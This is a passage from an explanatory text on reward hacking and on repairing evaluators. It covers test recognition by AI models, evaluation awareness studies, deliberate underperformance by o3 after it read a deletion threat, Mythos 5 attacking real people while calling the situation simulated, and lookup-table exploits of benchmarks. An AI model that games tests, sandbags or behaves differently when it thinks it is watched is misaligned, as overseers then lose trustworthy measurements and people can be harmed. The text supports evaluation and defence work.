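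Suspicious code alone does not confirm an exploit. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, point out that the code may never run, or may make no difference because the solution is correct. They confirm a hack only when a program contains a known trick, passes the ordinary evaluator and fails a stricter one that runs the same inputs in isolation. A program may also fail the stricter evaluator for unrelated reasons, so that failure alone is not conclusive.

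Next, the builder can run the candidate on new cases chosen to separate the remaining explanations. As in metamorphic testing, slightly altered copies of visible tests can expose memorised answers. Adding a comment to a C program changes its fingerprint but not its output, so the 2,900-line table would fail on the altered program, but a genuine compiler would be unaffected. If the candidate passes the altered copies but fails whenever two features meet, it is probably incomplete. If it fails only on very large inputs, a longer time limit will show whether it is wrong or just slow.

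Disabling a suspect part and scoring the candidate again shows what that part contributes.

| Visible score | Held-out score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | The part helps only with the visible tests |
| Falls | Falls | The part does real work |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The part makes no difference on these tests |
| Stays the same | Rises | The part contains a bug |

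Removing an exploit can also show how much of a gap it explains. Suppose Codex had added its table to the genuine compiler instead of replacing it, and the combined program scored 97% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. Removing the table would return the visible score to 53%. The table would account for 44 points of the 54-point gap, and the other ten would need a separate explanation.

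Sometimes it makes more sense to change part of a program than to remove it. GPT-5 flagged one EvilGenie submission as relying on a rule of thumb because it contained a number that was tuned for performance, according to a comment. The program turned out to be correct for any value above a certain threshold, and the number affected only its speed. Running the program with a few other values would have supported this finding.

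The failed tests need checking too. Someone should work out the expected answer from the specification before looking at what the candidate returned. In OpenAI's second audit, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own judgement before seeing the automated analysis. If the specification allows several answers, or the test depends on something the specification doesn't mention, the builder should drop or repair that test for every candidate and recalculate all the scores.

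A passing reference solution is only partial evidence that a test is fair. The original fix in SWE-bench passes the test that requires `get_annotation` because the same developers chose the name and wrote the test. A second correct solution, written by someone who has seen only the specification, is a better check. Looking at which tests fail across many candidates also helps. A test that nearly all of them fail may be hard or broken, and should be one of the first that reviewers read.

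Some cases remain unclear. In one task, Khalifa and colleagues asked for the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. The visible tests were 3 and 7, both prime, and a model's program returned 1 for every input. A comment in the code said it did this to make the test pass. Without the comment, a reader might have wondered whether the model had misunderstood the task. Even without settling that question, the builder can improve the tests by adding an input such as 6, for which the right answer is 3.

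## Checking for candidates that recognise the test

A candidate that detects tests and behaves differently in them can do equally well on visible and held-out tests and still fail in use. Adding more scenarios won't expose this *test recognition* if they all contain the cue that the candidate reacts to. The gap between visible and held-out scores, V − H, is then zero, and the whole error lies in H − U, the difference between held-out scores and real use.

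The cue can be as simple as an input's dimensions, which triggered the shortcut in GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel. A builder can easily vary dimensions, but a cue that comes from the test procedure itself, such as the rollers under a car in a laboratory, is harder to remove because every scenario run there shares it.

### Organisms that played dead

Lehman and colleagues describe how this happened to Charles Ofria, who was studying *digital organisms*, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ofria wanted to know how they cope with high mutation rates. They could become robust, so that mutations did less harm, or they could copy faster by performing certain tasks that sped up their code.

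To study robustness alone, Ofria tried to block every mutation that raised the copying rate. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. The system eliminated mutants that copied faster than their parents and left the rest in the population.

Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied quickly in the main environment. They did not need to understand the test, because any fast mutant that happened to stop on those inputs survived and passed the response to its descendants.

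Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now used the randomness to perform the forbidden tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could copy faster in the main environment.

The solution that finally worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and eliminate any organism that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors. An organism could then escape elimination only by copying slowly there, the one place where copying fast would benefit it. The account gives no figures, but it describes two problems that are easy to confuse. At first the organisms recognised the test, until random inputs stopped them. They then got through by luck,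 because the system tested each mutant only briefly.

### Why repeating the test may not be enough

Repeating the test makes it harder to pass by luck. An organism that performs the task half the time passes one test with probability 0.5 and ten independent tests with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. But among 100,000 such mutants, about 98 would still pass all ten, and even a few survivors can spread because they copy faster than everything around them. Ofria's original test also compared each mutant only with its parent, so a fast mutant that passed would have set a higher limit for its own offspring.

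Selection can also respond to the extra tests. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability q each time, and its benefit in the main environment is proportional to q. It passes n independent tests only if it doesn't perform the task in any of them, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Its expected benefit is therefore proportional to q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is highest when q = 1/(n + 1).

| Independent tests | Most successful rate of performing the task | Chance of passing every test | Expected benefit, q(1 − q)ⁿ |
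|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 9% | 39% | 0.035 |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 0.004 |

In this simple model, the most successful organism always has more than a one-in-three chance of passing, however many tests there are. Extra tests only make it misbehave less often. That may be good enough when the misbehaviour is a slightly raised copying rate, but not when it is occasionally deleting a customer's data.

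These figures also assume that the tests are independent. If an organism's behaviour depends on something that stays the same in all ten runs, it passes them all with probability 0.5, so fresh random draws help only if they change that factor.

### Diesel cars on rollers and on the road

Regulators in the United States and Europe used to approve cars by running them through a set pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) measured emissions on the road instead, in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They tested three diesel cars on planned routes in California for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State.

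Two of the three were Volkswagens. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for harmful nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the laboratory test from signals such as steering wheel position, and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. A car on rollers doesn't need to steer at any speed, so trying new speed patterns in the laboratory would not have removed that cue.

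European diesels were also much dirtier on the road. Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues (2014), in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars*, analysed road tests of 15 cars that covered more than 6,400 kilometres. The cars emitted on average about seven times as much nitrogen oxide as the latest European standard, Euro 6, allowed, according to Zemo's *On-road NOx emissions exceed Euro 6 limits by 7 times*. Emissions varied widely between models, so at least some manufacturers already had the technology to do better.

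Excess emissions on the road don't prove that a car recognises the test. The manufacturer may instead have tuned the engine to the speeds and temperatures used in the laboratory, which is ordinary overfitting to a fixed test. Inspecting the software can show which happened, but the harm to people who breathe the exhaust is the same in both cases.

Tightening the limit without changing the test reduced emissions much less than the new limits suggested. ICCT's *Emisiones en carretera de automóviles diésel de última generación* (2014) estimates that European limits fell by 85% between 2000 and 2014, while road emissions fell by only about 40%. The ratio of road emissions to the limit therefore grew by a factor of four (0.60/0.15).

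The European Union then added a road test, which became binding for new models in September 2017. Its first phase let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, according to the ICCT. The Euro 6 laboratory limit was 80 milligrams per kilometre, so cars could emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre in the road test.

Transport & Environment (2018), a campaign group, reported on more than 700,000 roadside measurements of passing cars from 2011 to 2017. Diesels built to earlier standards, from Euro 2 to Euro 5, averaged 1,000 to 1,150 milligrams per kilometre. Euro 6 diesels averaged 450, less than half as much but still over five times the limit. Nearly all of this improvement came before the road test was compulsory, so the test itself can't explain much of it. Reaching 168 would take a further cut of 63%, and the measurements end too early to show whether later cars achieved it.

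Trucks and buses offer indirect evidence that a compulsory road test works, because European rules already required them to meet emissions limits on the road. Just Auto's *Cars emit more NOx than trucks and buses* describes an ICCT comparison in which modern diesel cars emitted more than twice as much nitrogen oxide as modern trucks and buses, despite being far smaller. The ICCT attributed much of the difference to regulation. Heavy vehicles also have more room for exhaust-cleaning equipment, so the comparison is not conclusive.

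A car can also recognise a road test or be overfitted to it. The European rules specify ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a car can meet the limit within those ranges but exceed it in colder weather or under harder acceleration. Roadside sensors help check for this because they measure whatever drives past, under whatever conditions. In the 2011–2017 data, the worst tenth of Euro 6 diesels produced a quarter of the group's pollution. These cars emitted about 1,100 milligrams per kilometre, which was two and a half times the group average and no cleaner than much older cars.

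### How often AI models suspect a test

Researchers call test recognition in AI models *evaluation awareness*. A model can write something like "this may be a test" in its reasoning, or it can recognise the test without mentioning it.

In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models' remarks about being evaluated were extremely rare in tasks that tempt them to cheat. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few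 months.

A model that often says it might be in a test can't necessarily tell tests from real use. If it says so in 96% of tests and 95% of real conversations, it can hardly distinguish them, so the builder needs both numbers. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as evaluations. It was especially suspicious of real conversations that contained harmful or strange requests.

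A low figure isn't reassuring either, because models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with a *probe*, a simple formula that calculates one quantity from a model's internal activity. They built it from pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and applied it to benchmark questions and real user requests.

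At each model's best layer, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.7. This means it would rank a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random ordinary request over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model suspected a test, and the probe could not predict which prompts would lead a model to say it suspected one. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary requests in style and subject, so the probe may have partly detected those differences.

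### Whether suspicion changes what a model does

A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested matters to an evaluator mainly if the model also acts on it, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that voiced suspicion refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that voicing suspicion had little effect. A correlation between suspicion and refusal is hard to interpret because a harmful request can cause both.

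Changing the cue but not the task, as in an orientation test, is more informative. If a sentence announcing a test changes a candidate's behaviour, the candidate depends on something it should ignore. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this by adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a *honeypot*, a task built to tempt a model into cheating.

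Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and in 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it, so the newer model changed its behaviour much more when told about the test. peralice calls these results tentative because they took only a couple of days and cover one task. The change also need not be deceptive, since a model might read the sentence as a hint that the user wants the rules followed strictly.

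The same post describes a case where honeypots alone could have misled an evaluator. Across a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But Fable 5.2 exploited an accidental flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice suspects the model has mostly become better at avoiding recognisable traps. Anthropic and AISI similarly disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better in a replayed security incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the possible explanations are better training and awareness of the evaluation.

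Announcing a test also affects *value leakage*, in which a model's own values silently influence its answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and the models voiced more suspicion and showed much less bias. The researchers concluded that the original bias was unlikely to come from the models secretly recognising the test, because models that had already recognised it would have learned nothing new from the note.

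Telling a model that it is being tested can be informative even when its behaviour doesn't change. Fable 5.1 still cheated in about half its runs after being told, so it was evidently not hiding its cheating from evaluators. A model that behaves well whether or not it is told may behave the same way outside tests, or it may have already recognised this one. To find out which, the builder has to remove the cues that give the test away.

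Models can also lower their scores on purpose, much as Ofria's organisms did. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that the developers would delete high-scoring models. It worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing set. This doesn't show that o3 could detect an unannounced test, because the note revealed the test and gave it a reason to fail.

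*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's finding that test awareness shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of automated audits, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic based the figure on readings of the model's internal activity. It did not report whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, so readers can't tell how far to discount the safety results. cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A model with perfect invariance could recognise every test without making the results less trustworthy.

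### Making tests harder to recognise

A candidate that can't tell tests from real use can behave differently in them only by chance. Suppose a scenario is equally likely to be a test or real use, and the best possible detector is right a fraction a of the time. A candidate's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can then differ between tests and real use by at most 2a − 1. If the difference were larger, the candidate's behaviour would make a better detector. At a = 0.5 the limit is zero, which Ofria achieved by matching the inputs. At a = 0.6 it is 0.2, and at a = 0.9 it is 0.8. Nobody has the best possible detector, though, and a poor detector's failure to spot the tests is only weak evidence that the limit is small.

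Kissane and colleagues measured realism in a similar way. They used Petri, an AI auditor that plays the user and simulates the environment another model works in. In their audits, Petri gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a programming bug and a test that no honest fix could pass, and told it not to modify the tests. A separate AI judge then read one transcript from an audit and one from a real coding session and tried to pick the real one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit, so 50% would mean it did no better than chance.

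Petri normally has to make up the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the code the model works on, and these often give away the test. When Kissane and colleagues supplied ones from actual use, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge still picked out the audit in about two-thirds of pairs.

Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide. These models may cheat at much the same rate whether or not they suspect a test, or they may still have recognised most of the improved audits. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model may change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure which situation it is in.

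The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. With 50 audits in each setting and a model that cheats in about half of them, the standard error of the difference between two settings is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or ten percentage points, so only a difference of about 20 points or more would stand out clearly from chance.

Realistic surroundings help less when the task looks like a test. In another scenario, the model received alerts that somebody was about to shut it down, and it had a chance to prevent the shutdown. With real prompts and tools, the win rate against a mixed set of real conversations stayed near zero. Rewriting the story to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the rewritten story raised it only to 19.3%. A builder should therefore first ask whether anything like the task happens in real use.

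### When a model mistakes real use for a test

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by getting malicious code into software they used. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

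An evaluator who discounted bad behaviour whenever a model's output included "this is only a simulation" would therefore have missed a useful warning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated.

A model could avoid detection without recognising tests, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when it was sure that it was in real use. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses the ability to recognise real use, called *deployment awareness*, and proposes making real use look more like a test so that the model can never be sure. The paper offers this as an untested idea for discussion. It would have little effect on a model like Mythos 5 in the July incident, which misbehaved while reasoning that it was in a simulation.

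## Repairing the evaluator and searching again

Once a builder knows how an exploit works, the next step is to change the evaluator and run the search again. This often takes several rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Run the search.
2. Inspect the highest-scoring candidates and work out how they get their scores.
3. Change the evaluator by varying another condition, correcting the scoring rule or simulator, or adding a *constraint*, which is a rule that every candidate must satisfy whatever its score.
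4. Check that the new evaluator rejects the exploit and still accepts a known good solution.
5. Rescore the old candidates and drop those that now fail.
6. Search again.

The fifth step is easy to forget. Suppose an exploit scored 0.95 under the old evaluator, and the best legitimate candidate scores 0.70 under the new one. If the search keeps the old score, the exploit stays at the top of the ranking and keeps producing offspring. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Its system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read each candidate that passes the evaluator, and bars any that look like hacks from becoming parents.

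Rescoring may still leave candidates related to the exploit in the population, so starting over is safer when the search takes little compute. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve users often run an exploratory search, watch where it goes, and restart it with a modified set-up. One user's search had defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant. Another user said that closing the loopholes takes "a lot of effort".

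A repair prompted by a failed held-out test also uses up that test, so the builder needs new ones for the final score.

### Solar panels that floated

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a search at Google that needed at least two rounds of repair. A flat solar panel collects little energy when the sun is low, and at seven in the morning on the longest day of the year in Boston it catches only about a third of the direct sunlight available. Walls and folded surfaces can do better, so the researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that lists the corners of triangular panels. The score was the energy the structure would collect in Boston on 21 June.

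The evaluator moved the sun every six minutes from sunrise to sunset, which gave about 150 positions. At each position, it divided the panels into small cells and traced a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hit another panel, the cell was in shadow. The evaluator then added up the light the cells absorbed, including light reflected once from other panels.

The first search found designs about four times as good as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung in mid-air, and light arriving at a low angle passed underneath. Google's Antigravity, the coding agent that helped inspect the results, identified the problem and proposed a connectivity check. The check starts from the triangles that touch the ground, moves to every triangle that shares a corner with one of them, and continues until it can reach no more. If any triangles remain unreached, the design gets a heavy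 penalty. The search also placed panels outside the permitted space to avoid shadows. A strict limit on coordinates prevents this.

The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between the stacked panels were so small that the ray tracer missed the solid surface in between, so several panels could collect the same sunlight. The researchers added penalties for overlapping panels.

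The 150 sun positions didn't prevent either exploit, because a panel can float regardless of where the sun is, and the evaluator used the same faulty shadow calculation at every position. Both repairs constrained the design rather than adding test conditions. The connectivity check only tests whether the parts touch, so a panel attached at a single corner passes even if the structure wouldn't stand up in a wind.

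Varying the ray tracer might have caught the second exploit. The evaluator could have scored each winner again with cells half as wide, or with the grid rotated. The floating panels would have kept their scores, but the slivers might have lost much of theirs because the new rays would start from different points. If the error came from rounding across tiny gaps, however, extra rays could repeat it, and enlarging the whole design tenfold would be a better test. A sound design should then collect 100 times as much energy, while the wider gaps might be large enough for the ray tracer to handle correctly.

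A limit from physics would be more general. At any moment, the panels can't absorb more direct sunlight than crosses the structure's outline as seen from the sun. If the evaluator counted full sunlight for each of two panels stacked face-on to the sun, the total would be almost twice that limit.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited similar gaps in mathematical searches when verifiers checked a condition such as "positive everywhere" only at separate points. A function can pass those checks and still be negative between those points.

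After the repairs, the solar search produced these designs:

| Design | Limit on panel area, relative to the base | Energy in one day (mW·h) | Relative to a flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1× | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| Two walls and a roof, open to north and south | 3× | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, designed by people | 5× | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| Box open to the south with a central divider | 5× | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
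| Tilted waffle of crossed walls | 20× | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

The yields fit a model a few centimetres across, not the 20-metre box in the paper, so only the ratios between designs mean much. With the same area of panels, the best design beats the human one by 2.9%. That lead is small given that the simulator had already needed two corrections, and a second, independent ray tracer would be a good way to confirm it.

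Brenner and colleagues see the waffle's result as a hint of a physical ceiling. But the search may have ended before it found the best design, because the better 5× design also meets the 20× limit. The waffle's north-south walls are vertical, but its east-west walls tilt south by 19 degrees, the noon sun's angle from vertical in Boston on the one day the evaluator used. In late December that angle is about 66 degrees. The researchers chose a single day for illustration, but anyone building one of these structures would have to test it on other dates.

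### Jumping creatures and collapsed carbon

The solar search reached plausible designs after its repairs, but two older cases in the collection by Lehman and colleagues went less well. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally, though, a tall tower that never moved won because its centre of gravity was already high.

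Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing. Some creatures in the next experiments had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They appeared to jump almost ten times as well as before, but they were kicking the foot of the pole off the ground and toppling head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

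Both exploits turned body height into score, and the repair blocked only one way of doing so. Testing the creatures on other surfaces or from other starting angles would probably not have helped much. A better measure might be the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment, since a toppling creature's head comes down as its foot goes up. But this measure would still give high scores to creatures that exploited a collision bug in Karl Sims's simulator, which shot into the air when they knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way. Those creatures did leave the ground, so the bug itself needed fixing.

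William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. They had a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search used it to score candidates. The winning arrangement put every atom at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

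A well-tested formula has usually been tested on realistic arrangements of atoms. A search that can place atoms anywhere can easily produce unrealistic ones, and forbidding one impossible arrangement does not rule out the others. It would probably have been more useful to limit the search to distances between atoms at which the physicists trusted their formula.

### Whether repairs only move the exploit

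These cases suggest that repairing the evaluator may just lead the search to a different exploit. A search tends to return the high-scoring candidate that is easiest to find, so whether a repair works depends largely on whether a real solution is easier to find than every remaining exploit.

Suppose a million random candidates include two real solutions and 144 exploits. The exploits are of five kinds, with 100, 30, 10, 3 and 1 candidates respectively. The search stops at the first candidate with a high score, and each repair removes the most common remaining kind of exploit.

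| Kinds of exploit removed | Chance that the search stops at a real solution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 100% |

A builder who gives up after two repairs would probably have seen nothing but exploits, although the chance of success has already risen ninefold.

Varying the test conditions helps when it makes an exploit harder to find. Suppose a program can store the answer to each scenario, and finding each stored answer takes ten attempts, while finding a general method takes 1,000. With 20 scenarios, finding all the stored answers takes 200 attempts, so the search will probably find them first. With 200 scenarios, it takes 2,000, which is more than the general method needs. An invariant exploit, which works in every scenario, takes the same number of attempts to find however many scenarios there are, so variation never makes the real solution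 easier to find by comparison.

Lehman and colleagues describe several of the known cases, including soft robots that vibrated across the ground and video game characters that wiggled up walls. The soft robots had shrunk to a few cells, which made the simulator take larger time steps and miss the moment when they sank into the floor. The simulator then pushed them back out, which gave them free energy.

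| Exploit | Change to the evaluator | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that relied on food and poison alternating | Shuffled the order | The exploit stopped working |
| Soft robots that vibrated | More damping, a larger minimum size and a new time-step rule | More realistic movement |
| Game characters that climbed walls | Fixed the physics bug | They walked around the walls |
| Floating solar panels | Connectivity check | Slivers and stacked panels |
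| Slivers and stacked panels | Penalties for overlap | Plausible designs |
| Motionless towers | New measure of height | Somersaults |
| Carbon atoms at a single point | Ban on overlapping atoms | Another impossible arrangement |
| GenProg's incorrect patches | New tests that exposed them | No patches at all |

The game characters fit the argument well, because walking around a wall is not difficult once climbing it is impossible. Krcah's creatures also fit, because toppling takes one kick, while jumping needs a body and a controller that work together. When the real solution is out of reach, as it was for GenProg, removing the exploits leaves the search with nothing to find.

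Only the first repair in the table varied a test condition. The others changed the simulator or the scoring, or added tests or constraints. The train puzzles and CoinRun provide better evidence for variation. Renaming the trains during training kept a model from learning to list them by name, and moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels made agents look for it. In both cases, the exploit relied on something the builder could easily change, and the model was able to do the real task.

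Explaining an exploit by saying it was easier to find than a real solution risks circular reasoning, because one can say this about any exploit a search returns. Long and Rinard's count of correct and incorrect patches is one of the few independent measurements of this relative difficulty, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for creatures or solar panels.

The difficulty of finding an exploit also matters less in a long search, which can find a real solution first and later replace it with an exploit that scores higher. The floating panels scored about four times as much as a flat panel, while the best legitimate design scored 2.3 times as much. A search that ran long enough to find both would keep the floating panels. In one SpecBench run, a lookup table replaced an agent's genuine compiler in this way. So a repair also has to lower an exploit's score below that of an honest solution.

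*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tested repeated repairs on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's answers. An adversary searched for bad answers that got high grades, and the system patched the rubric after each success. In 247 of 293 cases (84%), the adversary found a new exploit after the first patch. But the exploits' average scoring lead over an honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01 as the system rewrote a task's rubric. The honest answer scored higher than the exploit on 33% of the tasks after repair, compared with 0.1% before.

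The quality of the patch also matters. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that loopholes in simulated regulations kept accumulating over 100 rounds because many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact.

### Tests that evolve with the candidates

A builder can automate part of the cycle by running a second search for tests that the candidates fail. Hillis (1990) did this for sorting networks in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. The best human-designed network for 16 numbers used 60 comparisons.

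Hillis first scored each network by the share of sample lists that it sorted correctly. After a few generations, almost every viable network could sort most of the lists, so the tests hardly distinguished between them. The best network used 65 comparisons. He then evolved the tests too. Each test, or "parasite", was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and its score was the number of lists that a neighbouring network failed to sort. If many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exposed it multiplied, and the networks came under pressure to change. With evolving tests, the best network used 61 comparisons. Testing also took less computation, because a few difficult lists were enough for each network.

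Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but he described only the evolved version in detail, so the comparison between 65 and 61 doesn't show how much of the benefit came from evolving the tests and how much from merely changing them.

Sorting networks suit this method unusually well. Every list is a valid test, and its correct answer is obvious. A network can only swap numbers, so it can't return an empty list. The final check can also be exact, because a network that sorts all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 numbers. Evolved tests can reveal a candidate's failures, but like any other new inputs, they can't correct the rule that decides what counts as failure.

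### When the tests become too hard

Evolving tests can also stop a search from making progress. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes three common failures. In *cycling*, candidates and tests repeat the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, each beating its latest opponent without improving overall. *Overspecialised* candidates handle only part of the problem. *Disengagement* happens when one side wins every contest, so all the candidates get the same score and selection becomes random.

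Tests of medium difficulty give a search the most information because they separate the most pairs of candidates, with one passing and the other failing. Among 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs. A test that 50 candidates pass separates 2,500 of them, one that 99 pass separates 99, and one that nobody passes separates none. But a parasite that earns a point for each candidate it defeats scores highest when nobody can pass it.

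One remedy is to reward tests for winning only some of the time. If a test beats a share x of its opponents, a method called *reduced virulence* gives it the score

f = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where the builder chooses v between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1, a test that beats everybody gets the top score. With v = 0.5, the top score goes to a test that beats half its opponents, and one that beats everybody gets zero. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) tried this on sorting networks and reported results suggesting that it can help. The usual remedy for cycling is an archive of past winners that new candidates also have to face.

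When a language model writes tests, a test may be impossible to pass only because it is invalid. *Code-A1* (2026) rewards the test-writing model for valid tests as well as difficult ones. But rewarding only tests that correct programs pass encourages trivial tests, according to *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

*ACE* (2026) discards any test that every candidate fails, on the grounds that such tests usually contain invalid inputs. This rule is sensible for generating training data but risky for finding exploits. If every candidate relies on the same exploit, they will all fail a test that exposes it, and the rule will discard the most useful test available. Running a known correct solution on the test first would prevent this.

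### Automating the repairs

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the whole cycle with three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task, a fixer changes the evaluator to block the exploit, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. Their audit of five benchmarks shows the need for such a method, since AI models managed to cheat on 323 of the 1,968 tasks (16%).

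On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues collected 49 attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored them against each successive version of the evaluator that the loop produced. At first, 76% succeeded. After five rounds none did, but the evaluator also rejected every honest kernel. When the researchers relaxed the rules that were too strict, 61% of the attacks worked again. After the same relaxation, the round-eight evaluator still stopped every attack and accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels.

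The excessive strictness came from the check on honest solutions. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which didn't load a custom kernel in the standard way. When the fixer banned the standard method, the reference solution therefore still passed. In round 11, the fixer tried a sample kernel, noticed the problem and corrected it, and 94% of Gemini's honest kernels then passed. Two rounds later, it had copied the ban back from other tasks, and the pass rate returned to zero. A builder can guard against this kind of cycling in the evaluator by keeping every confirmed exploit and a varied set of honest solutions, and running all of them after each repair.

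The results were weaker on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which are more varied and don't all share one evaluator. After the repairs, the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for unprompted attacks, but only from 50% to 39% for attacks based on published exploits. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the tests. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but in that test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

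*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that no fixed evaluator can stay effective as coding agents improve. It judges evaluators by whether they are cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to what people want, and robust against exploits. Most have only two of these qualities. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. AI judges are cheap and more faithful than tests, but easier to exploit. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive to use on every candidate.

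The team therefore combined tests with a monitor that reads the agent's actions during training and penalises suspicious ones, such as looking up the published fix. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examined new runs and added any recurring tricks to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the model used such tricks to pass 0.56% of tasks, compared with 28.57% for a model trained without the monitor. It passed 60.53% of tasks without tricks, compared with 40.22% for the other model.

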